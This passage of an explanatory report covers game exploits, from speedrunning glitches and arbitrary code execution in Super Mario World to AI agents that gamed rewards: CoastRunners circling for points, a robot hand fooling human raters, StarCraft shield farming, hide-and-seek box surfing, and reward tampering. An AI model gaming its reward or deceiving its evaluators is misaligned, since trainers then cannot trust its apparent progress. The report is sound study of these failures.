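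The bans of May 2026 addressed another loop that took too long to play. *Banned and Restricted May 18 2026* (Klomparens and Klomparens, 2026) removed Lotus Field from Modern because it strengthened a deck whose complicated turns were "a nightmare for tournament logistics". Wizards had said the previous November that it was watching this deck, then waited six months to see whether the problem would get worse. On the same day, it banned Phlage, Titan of Fire's Fury, a card from the same set as Nadu. Most of Modern's faster creature decks had either adopted Phlage's combination with another card or almost disappeared.

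None of these announcements describes another card that Wizards rewrote after playtesting and printed without testing the new version. That is weak evidence that Wizards has applied Majors's first lesson, because the company rarely explains how it developed a card. The number of bans is no better a measure, since it also rises when Wizards becomes quicker to ban cards.

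## Speedrunning: how glitches are found, used, patched and ruled out

A speedrun is an attempt to finish a game as fast as possible under rules that a community has agreed on, so runners hope to find faults that let them skip an hour of play. They study a single game as closely as *Magic* players studied Nadu, some for decades.

*We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025) traces speedrunning to the 1990s, when the shooting game *DOOM* set target times for its levels. *DOOM* could also save a performance as a small file containing only the player's inputs, which other players could replay in their own copy of the game. Each file therefore contained the steps needed to reproduce the run, while CCP's bug reports often lacked such steps. Speedrun.com, the most popular site for sharing runs, now holds more than 5.4 million of them.

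Some shortcuts don't depend on faulty code. O'Reilly's *Sequence-Break Quake* describes a level of the shooting game *Quake* in which players are supposed to search a maze of corridors for two keys. John Romero, who built the level, didn't notice that a player could jump from a balcony near the start to another near the exit. With that jump, the level takes ten seconds, or seven with a jumping technique that builds up speed. The jump and the balconies work as designed, so this is a rule exploit. The tricks that skip hours of play are usually glitches, and finding them takes a more methodical search.

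### How glitch hunters work

Glitch hunters, who look for new tricks, often use an emulator, a program that imitates a console on an ordinary computer. It can advance the game one frame at a time, where a frame is one of the 30 or 60 pictures the game draws each second, and it can save the game's complete state and return to it later. Suppose a hunter suspects that Mario will pass through a wall if he jumps on exactly the right frame within a certain second. At 60 frames a second, the hunter can load the same saved state 60 times and try each frame once. Someone playing normally could try for weeks without knowing which frames they had tested. *Civilization* players also reloaded saved games to retry battles, but they could not control the timing so finely.

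People use the same tools to write tool-assisted speedruns, which are lists of the buttons to press on every frame that software then plays back perfectly. Cook and colleagues stress that people compose these runs by hand, without AI search, and that this close work turns up exploits nobody would notice in normal play. The runs also show how fast a game can be finished. A person can equal the best tool-assisted run but never beat it, because the button presses from a faster run would become the new best tool-assisted run.

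Hunters also watch the numbers in the console's memory. TASVideos, a site that publishes tool-assisted runs, describes a program for doing this, called STROOP, in its guide to *Super Mario 64*. Hunters can see that Mario's speed went from −16 to −24 on some stairs, where an ordinary player might notice that he slid oddly. Hobbyists have also reconstructed readable code for the game from the data on the cartridge and published it in 2019, according to Game Developer's *Analysing the AI of Super Mario 64*, so anyone can now search the code for a missing check.

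Games often share code, so a trick from one is worth trying in another. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *SRM Primer* explains a memory glitch that works in *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, its sequel *Majora's Mask* and later remakes of both. Guides like this let newcomers build on what earlier glitch hunters found. They also record tricks with no known use. For example, the TASVideos guide includes a way to gain speed from the wind in *Super Mario 64* that takes minutes and saves no time.

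### Why a glitch can wait years for a use

Cook and colleagues point out that hunters often find glitches by accident and don't see at first how they could be useful. A game company's testers may ignore the same glitches because these don't spoil the game for ordinary players.

Some glitches go unused for years because they seem too hard to perform by hand. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a trick at the flagpole that ends each level appeared in tool-assisted runs for years before a glitch hunter published a reliable way to do it by hand in 2016. Another player worked out a faster route through one level in 2018, but nobody used it in a record run until 2023. On 31 October 2026 the record was 4:54.299, two frames slower than the best tool-assisted run under the same rules.

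Some tricks save time only in combination, so a glitch hunter who tests each one alone may dismiss them. *Super Mario Bros.* moves on from a finished level only at fixed moments, 21 frames apart, and a player who finishes between two of them has to wait for the next. Suppose the usual route ends 18 frames after one of these moments. A trick that saves 10 frames makes no difference alone, and neither does one that saves 9. Together they save 19, so the player finishes one frame before the earlier moment and the run is 21 frames shorter.

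### Super Mario 64: a speed limit in one direction

The backwards long jump is the best-known glitch in *Super Mario 64*. A long jump multiplies Mario's speed by 1.5. The code, reproduced in The Cutting Room Floor's *Bugs:Super Mario 64 (Nintendo 64)*, then lowers any result above 48 to 48. The game stores backward speed as a negative number, which is never above 48, so the check doesn't limit backward speed.

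Another of the programmers' safeguards was drag, which slows Mario in the air whenever he moves backwards faster than 16. An ordinary jump lasts long enough for drag to cancel the gain, so players who jump backwards across an open field don't build up speed, as one complained on the TASVideos forum. On a staircase, however, the game lifts Mario onto the next step almost as soon as he leaves the ground, so he can jump again before drag has removed much of the extra speed. Steep slopes, rising lifts and low ceilings interrupt the jump in other ways.

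The table starts from a speed of 16 in each direction and ignores drag.

| Long jumps | Forward speed | Backward speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 48 | 54 |
| 5 | 48 | 122 |
| 10 | 48 | 923 |
| 15 | 48 | 7,006 |

A player can make about 15 of these jumps in a second, or 30 in a second of game time by repeatedly pausing. TASVideos puts the actual gain at 45–50% per jump. At 45%, fifteen jumps would still take Mario's speed from 16 to about 4,200. The gains compound, as they did in the datacore loop in *EVE Online*, and so do small differences in starting speed. Ukikipedia, a wiki about the game, explains that runners therefore begin just below 16, where drag does not yet slow them. With a gain of 50%, each unit of speed lost before the first jump lowers the speed after the fifteenth by 438 units.

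Mario's speed is the distance he covers in one frame, and the game normally checks for walls at four points along the way. At the forward speed limit of 48, he moves 12 units between checks. At 7,006, he moves about 1,750, so he can pass through a door without touching it at any of the checks.

Players are supposed to collect at least 70 of the game's 120 stars before they can reach the final fight, because some doors stay shut until they have enough. Runners used this and other glitches to cut the number to 16, then 1, then 0.

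One more line of code, limiting backward speed, would have stopped the loop. The programmers probably relied on drag because it was enough in the cases they looked at, much as CCP's programmers assumed that a reactor without incoming links could not be running. The same limit is missing elsewhere in *Super Mario 64*. When Mario rides a turtle shell, the game limits his forward speed to 64 but not his backward speed, and a computer-controlled turtle that races him has no backward limit either. Fixing only the long jump would leave both of these faults in place.

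### Super Mario World: button presses that become a program

A console stores everything in memory as numbers, including the positions of enemies and the instructions that its processor carries out. These older machines don't reliably stop the processor from treating one as the other, so if it reaches the place where the game keeps positions, it carries them out as instructions. The runner dannyb explains in Digital Trends' *Ocarina of Time speedrunners break game new ways* that to exploit this, players need fine control over some region of memory and a way to send the processor there.

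In *Super Mario World*, players can write chosen numbers into memory by leaving turtle shells in exact spots, because the game stores each object's horizontal position in a table. The console's processor can read these numbers as instructions. For example, 169 means "load the number that follows", so a shell at position 169 and another at 28 could be read as "load 28". freek.dev's *Reprogramming Super Mario World* (2015) explains that the game is in mode 20 during a normal level and in mode 28 midway through the closing credits. Runners arrange shells so that the table, read as instructions, changes the mode from 20 to 28, which makes the game jump to its ending.

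Runners send the processor to the right place by creating a type of object that the game never uses. *Submission #4156* (Masterjun, 2014) describes one version. The player swaps an item in the mouth of Yoshi, Mario's dinosaur, for a flying block, then uses another glitch to create the unused object. When the program looks for the routine that controls this object, it jumps to the wrong address. Masterjun had arranged the other objects so that the processor went from there to the part of memory that records which buttons the player is pressing, and then ran the button presses as instructions.

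This made it possible to enter a program quickly. Each controller supplies 2 bytes, and adapters allow eight controllers, for 16 bytes in all. Masterjun's program read them three times per frame, which gave 48 bytes per frame, or about 2,900 bytes a second. In January 2014, a device pressed the buttons in front of an audience and turned Super Mario World into Pong and Snake. Hackaday's *Teaching Mario to Play Pong and Snake Through Innumerable Exploits* (2014) notes that the console was real and the cartridge unmodified.

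Masterjun had already used the glitch in an April 2013 run that jumped to the credits from one of the first two levels. He took seven more months to put his own games into the program (TASVideos, 2013). Later, a player called SethBling entered 331 bytes of code by hand. According to Digital Trends, he spent almost an hour placing Mario on exact pixels, and one mistake would have ruined the attempt. Masterjun's eight controllers could have supplied the same code in seven frames. People are still finding uses for such glitches. In July 2026, *Submission #10588* (IgorOliveira66X, 2026) presented a *Super Mario World* showcase that runs for 2 hours and 42 minutes.

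In 2019, runners discovered a different weakness in *Ocarina of Time*, 21 years after the game's release. If the game removes an object from memory while Link, the hero, is still holding it, the program keeps writing the object's position and angle to the old location, even if something else is now stored there. The player can therefore change that memory by moving and turning. Reid (2026) outlines a run in which the player alters the code of a hidden fairy, using values from the name entered for the saved game. When the player leaves the area, the game removes the fairy and, in doing so, runs the altered code, which turns the grass into an exit that leads towards the ending. Runs of this kind take less than four minutes.

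Runners usually count a game as complete when the credits appear, or when the player loses control for the last time. The credits are a proxy for having played the game through. Scully-Blaker's *A Practiced Practice* (2014) describes a run of *Pokémon Yellow*, a game about catching and training creatures, that reaches the ending without the game being played through. The hero walks out of his house and into the Hall of Fame, which records his victory after 0:00 of play, although he owns no creatures.

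*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) cites Masterjun's demonstration to illustrate how an agent might tamper with the process that calculates its reward. In theory, an agent playing *Super Mario World* could write itself a higher score. The paper describes such examples as somewhat contrived, and people with tools, rather than an agent, had worked out this one. But the example shows why a more accurate reward function would not be enough, since the agent would bypass it. Trainers would have to protect the software and hardware that hold the function.

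### What developers did about the tricks

Some developers remove tricks, some leave them in, and a few design games with them in mind. In *The Speedrunning museum of accidents*, Scully-Blaker (2018) calls these responses prevention, compromise and endorsement. Scully-Blaker considers prevention the most common, based on observation rather than a count.

In Nintendo's 2002 game *The Wind Waker*, Link sails between islands, and a voyage can take five minutes. Runners found that he could build up unlimited speed while treading water and then shoot across the sea in seconds. Before releasing a remake in 2013, Nintendo let people try it in shops, and a runner crashed the demonstration by performing the trick. The finished remake prevented the trick. Nintendo has not said why, or whether anyone there had noticed the crash.

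Many runners were unhappy about the fix because they thought the trick was too obscure to affect anyone else. To build up speed, a player has to spend a couple of minutes pausing the game each time Link changes direction, which nobody does by accident. Still, a fault that can crash the game is worth repairing even if few players will encounter it. Nintendo also added a faster sail because ordinary players had complained about the long voyages, though it was still much slower than the glitch. Bungie similarly made its missions more rewarding after slowing the loot cave.

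Gears for Breakfast, the small studio behind *A Hat in Time*, chose a compromise. In 2013 it gave an early version to Narcissa Wright, a well-known speedrunner who was likely to find faults that other testers would miss. The studio promised to fix any bugs found during development. After release, it would leave an exploit in the game if runners valued it and it was unlikely to spoil the game for regular players, for example because it needed a strange combination of buttons. It would still remove exploits that regular players might trigger by chance.

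The policy works because a speedrun of a single-player game, unlike an exploit in *EVE Online*, doesn't affect anyone else's game. The studio also benefited, since runners who expect a trick to be removed have a reason to keep quiet about it until release.

Developers rarely endorse glitches. Scully-Blaker found a few people who proposed games designed for speedrunning, but most of these games were never made, and runners showed little interest. Scully-Blaker also argues that nobody can program a glitch on purpose, because glitches are by definition unintended, and that runners would find new ways around any route designed for them. Both points are right, but a designer can adopt a trick after players find it, as the makers of *Tribes* did with skiing. Players then learn it like any other move. In *Celeste*, players can dash up through a row of spikes from below and jump off them without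 dying. Cook and colleagues report that this works in both the small 2015 original and the much larger 2018 game that grew out of it, but they don't say whether the developers kept it deliberately. Other developers leave the tricks alone and support runners in other ways, such as by adding a reliable timer.

May and McKissack (2022), in *Speedruns as assemblage*, studied videos in which developers watch people race through their games. The developers often compared the few minutes of a run with the time they had spent making the game. They also explained how the tricks resulted from systems they had built, and discussed regaining control by patching the game or working with the runners. May and McKissack don't report how often developers favoured each approach, and developers who agree to appear in such videos may be friendlier to runners than most.

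### Old versions and new categories

Nintendo could not change cartridges it had already sold, just as Wizards of the Coast could not change printed cards. It removed the backwards long jump from the Shindou edition of *Super Mario 64*, a later Japanese release, so the trick is also missing from versions based on that edition, such as the one in the 2020 collection *Super Mario 3D All-Stars*. Runners kept using older copies. The trick returned in a 2021 version for the Switch, according to Wikipedia's *Backwards long jump*. A fix lasts only as long as later releases are based on the fixed version, as CCP seems to have found when its points exploit returned in 2023.

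Runners choose which version of a game to play by how it affects their total time. One tool-assisted run of *Ocarina of Time* on TASVideos uses the first Japanese version because Japanese text appears faster and the memory glitch requires that version. Before anyone had found that glitch, another runner had bought an obscure Chinese console that ran the game with less delay. *Re-curating the Accident* (Scully-Blaker, 2016) describes how this runner prepared to finish the game in under 30 minutes in front of an audience. The runner recalled saying in January that the community had finally solved the category, then added that "this game never ends".

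A community can also leave a trick in the program and forbid it by rule. Runners divide each game into categories with different goals and restrictions. An "any%" run only has to reach the end of the game, while a "100%" run usually also requires most of the optional goals. Other categories forbid players from leaving the intended space of a level, or give everyone the same random seed so that luck matters less. Anyone can propose a category, but it usually becomes official only when several runners want to compete in it.

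Separate categories let speedrunners compete with or without glitches. *Super Mario Bros.* players compete in both any%, which allows glitches, and a glitchless category, which bans a short list of tricks by name. The glitchless record is 5:02.685, about 8.4 seconds slower than the any% record. *Ocarina of Time* can be exploited in far more ways, and its runners have found it much harder to define a glitch.

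### The glitchless rules of Ocarina of Time

According to the rules for glitchless runs of *Ocarina of Time*, a glitch is hard to define and the current wording is an imperfect result of voting. The rules give one principle, "If the means are not a glitch, neither are the ends", and then list permitted and banned techniques. The community has split the category in two, and one half allows some techniques that the other forbids.

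Scully-Blaker's 2014 article tried to define in general terms what counts as cheating. Implicit rules are what a player assumes about the game's world, for instance that Link can't walk through a closed door. Explicit rules are what the program enforces. A player who times a sideways hop correctly can push Link slightly into the wall and jump through the Door of Time, which skips the first three dungeons. The explicit rule is therefore that Link can't pass through doors except by this method. On this view, runners break implicit rules but are not cheating, because nobody can break an explicit one.

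Scully-Blaker also divided speedruns into two kinds. In a finesse run, the player uses no game-breaking glitches and plays like an extreme version of the designer's ideal player. In a deconstructive run, the player uses glitches to break the intended order of events and may skip hours of the game.

Ricksand's *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly* shows that these terms can't settle what belongs in a glitchless run. Implicit rules depend on what the average player expects, but it is unclear who that is, and current players' expectations change over time. Expectations are also hard to guess in a fantasy world. For example, one dungeon in *Ocarina of Time* is full of walls that look solid but must be walked through. Explicit rules allow too much. If players may do whatever the program allows, they may also use cheat codes, which the programmers included on purpose but speedrunners reject in every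 category.

Many common techniques also fit neither kind of run. Link moves faster backwards than forwards. If he jumps with a bomb that explodes in mid-air, the blast carries him further. Runners let him die because he then reappears at a fixed place, which may be closer to the next goal. Dying on purpose doesn't belong in a finesse run, because an ideal player wouldn't do it, but it isn't a glitch either, because dying works as the designers intended. Ricksand borrows a distinction from the YouTuber EZScape, who uses the word "exploit" only for an intended mechanic with an unintended result, which corresponds to what this report calls a rule exploit. The problem is then to find a principle that allows rule exploits but excludes glitches and cheat codes.

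### Tests from sport

Ricksand applies three theories from the philosophy of sport. Formalists hold that a game consists of its rules, so anyone who breaks them is no longer playing it. If the program is the rulebook, nobody can break the rules, so glitches and cheat codes are as acceptable as any other way of playing.

Conventionalists add the customs that players agree on. This matches what speedrunners do, and these customs can ban cheat codes, permit deathwarping (dying in order to travel), and settle how much of a game a player has to finish. But conventionalism describes the agreement without giving a reason for it, and the same run could set a record or be invalid depending on the date. In 2026, for example, the *Super Mario Bros.* community's moderators voted to ban switching between a keyboard and a controller during a run, then reversed the decision in July after complaints.

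Interpretivists look for the purpose behind the rules, such as the skills a sport is meant to test. Finishing quickly is not the purpose of most games, so a strict interpretivist would have to reject speedrunning altogether. Ricksand considers applying the theory to each mechanic separately. This would ban walking through walls, but it would also ban too many accepted techniques, such as deathwarping, because the game presents death as something to avoid.

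He also compares rule exploits with strategic fouls, in which a basketball player breaks a rule openly and accepts the penalty because it helps the team, whereas a cheat tries to avoid detection. A runner who lets Link die similarly accepts the penalty and uses it. In *The Wind Waker*, a runner can reduce Link's health to zero and pick up a healing item before the game registers his death, which is closer to cheating because it keeps the program from detecting what happened. The comparison separates these two cases well, but many exploits, such as moving Link backwards, have no penalty.

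Skill and entertainment value don't work as standards for judging speedrun techniques, though defenders of strategic fouls in sport argue that they take skill, and some writers also judge fouls by whether they make a game better to watch. An item in *Devil May Cry* kills every enemy on the screen and takes no skill to use, yet it is an ordinary part of the game. One glitch in *The Wind Waker* requires the player to crouch and stand up 70 times in a row, which is dull to watch, while some cheat codes might make a run more entertaining.

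### What is true in the game's world

Ricksand's own proposal, which draws on the philosophy of fiction, is that a runner may use a mechanic if doing so does not contradict what is true in the story's world. In *Ocarina of Time*, explosions push people, so Link may use a bomb to jump further. No law of nature in that world makes him visit the dungeons in order, so he may skip them if he can. Nothing in the story makes him invulnerable, so a cheat code for invulnerability is not allowed.

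| Test | Cheat code | Jumping through a closed door | Dying in order to travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalism, with the program as the rules | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Conventionalism | as agreed | as agreed | as agreed |
| Interpretivism, applied to each mechanic | banned | banned | banned |
| Truth in the fictional world | banned | banned | unclear |

Ricksand doesn't work through the last case under his principle, and the case is hard to decide. If Link really dies, someone who believes in the story has to explain why he is standing at the entrance a moment later. Runners also save, quit and reload the game to return to a convenient place. Nobody in the story saves or reloads anything, so the fiction neither permits nor forbids it.

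He also concedes that the principle doesn't apply to abstract games such as *Tetris*, which have no fictional world. It would change current rules enough to invalidate most existing glitchless records, which he accepts for the sake of a rule that isn't arbitrary. A fan could also argue that a glitch is simply magic. He replies that all interpretation of fiction faces this difficulty and that readers should add nothing the work doesn't support. That is reasonable advice, but people can still disagree about what the work supports. Ricksand, for example, is unsure whether the principle allows Link to jump further by swinging his sword in mid-air, and suggests that the weight of the sword might carry him.

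Unlike a vote, the principle gives runners a reason for their decisions, but someone still has to judge each technique separately.

### Ruling out a solution before anyone has found it

Ricksand's principle and the community's own slogan both apply to the means a runner uses, regardless of the result. This keeps the work manageable, because a community with 50 techniques has to make only 50 decisions. If it also judged combinations, it would face 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. The drawback is that a permitted technique remains permitted whatever it leads to. Runners accept this because they want surprising routes through the game, but a designer who cares about the result can't. Planting and felling trees is believable in the world of *Civilization*, and destroying an enemy's cargo ship is ordinary warfare in *EVE Online*, so both loops would pass Ricksand's test. CCP could condemn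 the *EVE* loop only by considering the whole sequence and what the reward was for.

Whether a trick is acceptable also depends on the purpose of the run. The same button presses that make a player jump through the Door of Time are good play in an any% run but grounds for disqualification in a glitchless one. Studying the program alone therefore can't show which techniques in *Ocarina of Time* are legitimate.

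A list can also name only what someone has already thought of. No list written before 2019 could have mentioned the glitch that rewrites the fairy's code. The word "glitchless" would still have covered it, because no reasonable person would call it normal play, but the word doesn't help decide whether a sword swing in mid-air counts as a glitch. The community therefore needs the general word for large surprises, the list for small disputes, and people to decide whatever neither one settles.

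Speedrunners can decide whether to allow a glitch after someone has used it. Moderators review a run once the player has finished it, and rejecting it only requires removing a time from the leaderboard. The player can return to permitted techniques the same evening. A trainer who notices an unwanted solution after the agent has earned reward for it can correct the rules just as easily, but the agent has already learned the solution and may need further training to stop using it.

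## AI agents that exploited video games and simulators

Most speedrunners know how the designer wanted people to play but choose to play differently. An agent trained on a video game is trained only to increase a numerical reward, and from 2016 on, researchers described many agents that did so in ways nobody had planned. Dharna and colleagues collected several of these accounts from the people involved. The agents were much simpler than today's language models, which makes the faults in their rewards and environments easier to see.

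### CoastRunners: a score in place of a race

In 2016 OpenAI used a set of racing games, including the boat race *CoastRunners*, to measure how well agents learned. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the game awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the agent's reward and assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

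The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared some time after a boat hit them. It turned in a wide circle, timing each lap to hit the targets just as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average, and more than a boat could by completing the course normally.

Dharna and colleagues doubt that the agent would have learned to circle on a track without the lagoon or with the targets elsewhere. A designer can't find such a loop by reading the reward function alone.

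OpenAI reported no fix for this agent, but suggested three ways to avoid the problem. Agents could imitate people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could judge the agent's attempts. Or an agent could train on many racing games and learn that finishing matters.

Agents have also exploited human judgement. In a 2017 experiment, people trained an agent to grasp an object with a simulated robot hand by comparing video clips and choosing the one in which the hand came closer to succeeding. The agent learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping from the single angle people saw. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

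Researchers also kept using game scores as rewards. Agents almost never win *NetHack*, a very hard dungeon game, so researchers usually train them on the score. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 contest, many high-scoring agents stayed on the first few levels and killed monsters there instead of going deeper.

### When circling is worth more than finishing

Training algorithms usually discount later rewards. They multiply a reward by a number γ, slightly below 1, for every step the agent has to wait for it. A reward of G for finishing after n steps is then worth γⁿG at the start. A loop that pays r every k steps, forever, is worth

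rγᵏ + rγ²ᵏ + rγ³ᵏ + … = rγᵏ / (1 − γᵏ)

The agent does better by looping whenever this sum exceeds γⁿG. In the earlier invented example, finishing earns 100 points and a ten-step loop earns 3. Suppose also that the agent needs 100 steps to finish.

| γ | Value of looping forever | Value of finishing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 0.6 | loop |
| 0.99 | 28.4 | 36.6 | finish |
| 0.999 | 298 | 90.5 | loop |

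With these numbers, finishing is better than looping only if γ lies between about 0.980 and 0.995. Below that range, the agent discounts the distant reward for finishing too heavily. Above it, the loop's small rewards add up to more over a long future. If the course took 200 steps, finishing would be worth only 13.4 at γ = 0.99, and the loop would be better at that value too.

With discounting, a large enough prize for finishing always beats a given loop, which isn't true without discounting if attempts can go on forever. For the 100-step course, the prize would have to exceed about 330 points at γ = 0.999 and about 756 at γ = 0.95. But a trainer can calculate the required prize only for a loop they already know about.

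### StarCraft II: shields that grow back

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in *StarCraft II* that researchers use to test teams of agents. A team wins by killing every enemy, but wins are too rare at first for most teams to learn from them alone. The default reward described in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) therefore also gives points for damage and for each enemy killed. *Grounded Answers for Multi-agent Decision-making Problem through Generative World Model* (2024) lists the bonuses as 10 points per kill and 200 for killing all the enemies.

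Some enemies have shields that slowly regrow. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that agents learned to spare these enemies, wait for the shields to recover and shoot the shields down again. In a battle against five enemies, killing them all earns 250 points in bonuses. If each unit of damage earned one point and the agents could shoot away 50 units of shield after each recovery (both figures are invented), five rounds of waiting and shooting would earn as much as all the bonuses.

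Dharna and colleagues mention a patch for this exploit but don't describe it. It evidently didn't remove the exploit everywhere, because *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the same behaviour two years after the benchmark came out. In one battle, three long-range soldiers faced five shielded enemies that could only fight at close quarters. After brief training, the team won almost every time. Then its average reward rose quickly while its win rate fell and became unstable. The reward alone would have looked like progress, but the researchers could see the problem because they also recorded how often the team won, which was the real goal.

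The agents mentioned earlier, which left the battlefield to the game's built-in AI until the researchers changed the boundary, came from the same benchmark. Jakob Foerster, another of the researchers, recalls that these agents trained without the extra rewards for damage and kills. Their reward was therefore closer to the real goal and had no shield loop to exploit, but they still avoided learning to fight. Foerster says this happened in the first experiments, whereas Dharna and colleagues elsewhere place it after the shield patch, so it is unclear whether that patch led the agents to start leaving the battlefield.

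### Paying for progress and charging for its loss

The shield loop earned the agents points because they were rewarded for doing damage and lost no points when the damage healed. The same fault had appeared earlier in reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a university lecture).

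Klassen reduces the problem to a short path. The agent loses 1 point for each move and gains 100 for reaching the goal, and a helpful trainer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent can go back and forth forever, gaining a point on each round trip. If the trainer also subtracts 3 points for every step back, the agent loses 2 points per round trip, as it did before the trainer added anything.

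Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The trainer gives every state s of the environment a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best policy, meaning the rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward, then stays the same whatever potential the trainer chose.

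A loop through three states A, B and C shows why. The three extra rewards, discounted to the start of the lap, are

[γΦ(B) − Φ(A)] + γ[γΦ(C) − Φ(B)] + γ²[γΦ(A) − Φ(C)]

The terms γΦ(B) and −γΦ(B) cancel, as do the two Φ(C) terms, which leaves (γ³ − 1)Φ(A). With γ = 0.99 and invented potentials of 10, 20 and 30 for A, B and C, the agent gains 9.8 points on the way to B and 9.7 on the way to C, then loses 20.1 on the return to A. After discounting, the agent loses about 0.3 points over the lap.

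That remainder is zero only if there is no discounting. With discounting, each lap earns a small amount if Φ(A) is negative, but the loop still gives no advantage. Endless laps earn −Φ(A) in total, the same as any other route from A to the end of an attempt, where the potential must be zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that single steps around a loop can earn reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

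For the StarCraft battles, a trainer could set the potential to the negative of the enemies' remaining health and shields. Agents would then earn points for damage and lose nearly the same number when shields regrew. Firaxis could have fixed the forest loop in *Civilization III* in a similar way, by deducting 10 units of production each time a player planted a forest.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling all of it, can make a worse policy earn the most reward unless the trainer knows more about the environment. This includes bonuses that an agent can collect only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate but can still make the agent prefer a different route. For example, if finishing earns 100 points and an optional milestone earns 120, the agent may give up the finish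 when it has time for only one of them.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested the difference on agents that had to cross a small grid through a gap in a wall or in a line of lava. One bonus rewarded an agent for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal but did not penalize it for moving away. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task. An agent could earn up to about 2 points after discounting by stepping back and forth between two squares, while reaching the goal earned less than 1, plus the bonuses on the way. With the same distances used as a potential, only 3 of 20 agents failed to learn.

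### What shaping cannot repair

Potential-based shaping can't correct a wrong reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that shaping shifts the value of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so the policies keep their order. If circling has a higher value than finishing under the original reward, it still does after shaping.

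Whether shaping could have helped in *CoastRunners* therefore depends on what counts as the original reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a badly designed shaping reward added to the goal of finishing. If so, a potential would have been a suitable remedy. But in OpenAI's own account, the score was the whole reward. Adding a potential to it would have left the agent circling, so the trainers would first have had to reward finishing the race.

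Reward shaping also can't fix a flaw in the environment. The StarCraft agents that left the battlefield were already earning a reward for the right result, and no potential function would have made them fight for it themselves.

The 1999 result also doesn't cover how an agent learns. In the lava experiment, the potential was negative everywhere except where an attempt ended. An agent halfway to the goal therefore got about 0.5 points for stepping into the lava, but at most 0.12 for a step in the right direction. The shaping rewards added up to the same total whether the agent died or reached the goal, so dying was never the best policy. But early in training, the agent hadn't yet learned what rewards came later, and 53% of attempts ended in the lava, compared with 23% without shaping.

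A better potential, based on the shortest route around obstacles, helped agents find the gap in the lava. But on the easier course with a wall, 3 of 10 agents with a narrow field of view got stuck in loops and never learned, while all 10 agents without shaping learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small reward this potential gave at every step, even to an agent that didn't move. They shifted the potential to give a small penalty for not moving, but 2 of 10 agents still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

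Later researchers tried to extend the guarantee to other kinds of extra reward. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), a 2015 method was meant to convert any ordinary reward into a potential-based one, but in 2022 another group showed that the conversion can change which policy is best. That group proposed reducing the extra rewards to zero by the end of training.

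### Hide-and-seek: a new exploit after each answer

The best-known exploits of a simulator come from a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained a team of hiders and a team of seekers in a simulated playground with boxes, ramps and walls that agents could move or lock in place. Each game lasted 240 steps. The hiders had the first 96 to prepare, and nobody scored during that time. At each later step, the hiders received 1 point if the seekers could see none of them and −1 if the seekers could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite.

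In early versions of OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, the playground had no edge. Hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders always won this way. The technology site Packt Hub, summarizing OpenAI's findings, says the hiders carried a box and did this only rarely.

The researchers added walls around the playground and a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside it. How often an agent receives such a penalty matters more than its size. Over the 144 scored steps, a hider gains 144 points if it is never seen and loses 144 if it is always seen. A hider who could run away would still benefit from doing so if it were penalized 10 points only once, but a penalty of 10 at every step would outweigh anything it could gain.

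The teams then went through a series of strategies, each a response to the last. After about 25 million attempts, the hiders built shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to climb over the shelter walls. The hiders learned 10 million attempts later to drag the ramps to the edge of the playground and lock them there. The researchers expected this to be the final stage.

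After 380 million attempts in all, however, the seekers found a way to use the locked ramps. They brought a box to a ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter. This worked because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and they could do so even when they weren't touching the ground. An agent that gripped the box beneath it therefore moved the box too. Baker told Quanta Magazine that box surfing had surprised the team, and OpenAI admitted that it hadn't known its environment allowed some of the strategies.

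Baker and colleagues report no fix for box surfing. The hiders learned to counter it by locking every box before they built their shelter. But teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes, and the hiders' average reward kept falling.

The hiders also discovered that if they pushed a ramp into a corner of the playground at the right angle, it went through the outer wall and out of the seekers' reach. The seekers discovered that they could launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp.

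A simulator that a neural network has learned from examples can have stranger flaws. In 2018 Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a network's imitation of the shooting game *Doom*. The agent learned to move in ways that stopped monsters from firing or put out their fireballs as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. Trainers can expose this kind of exploit by testing the agent in the original environment, if there is one.

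### Animated flowers and imaginary tools

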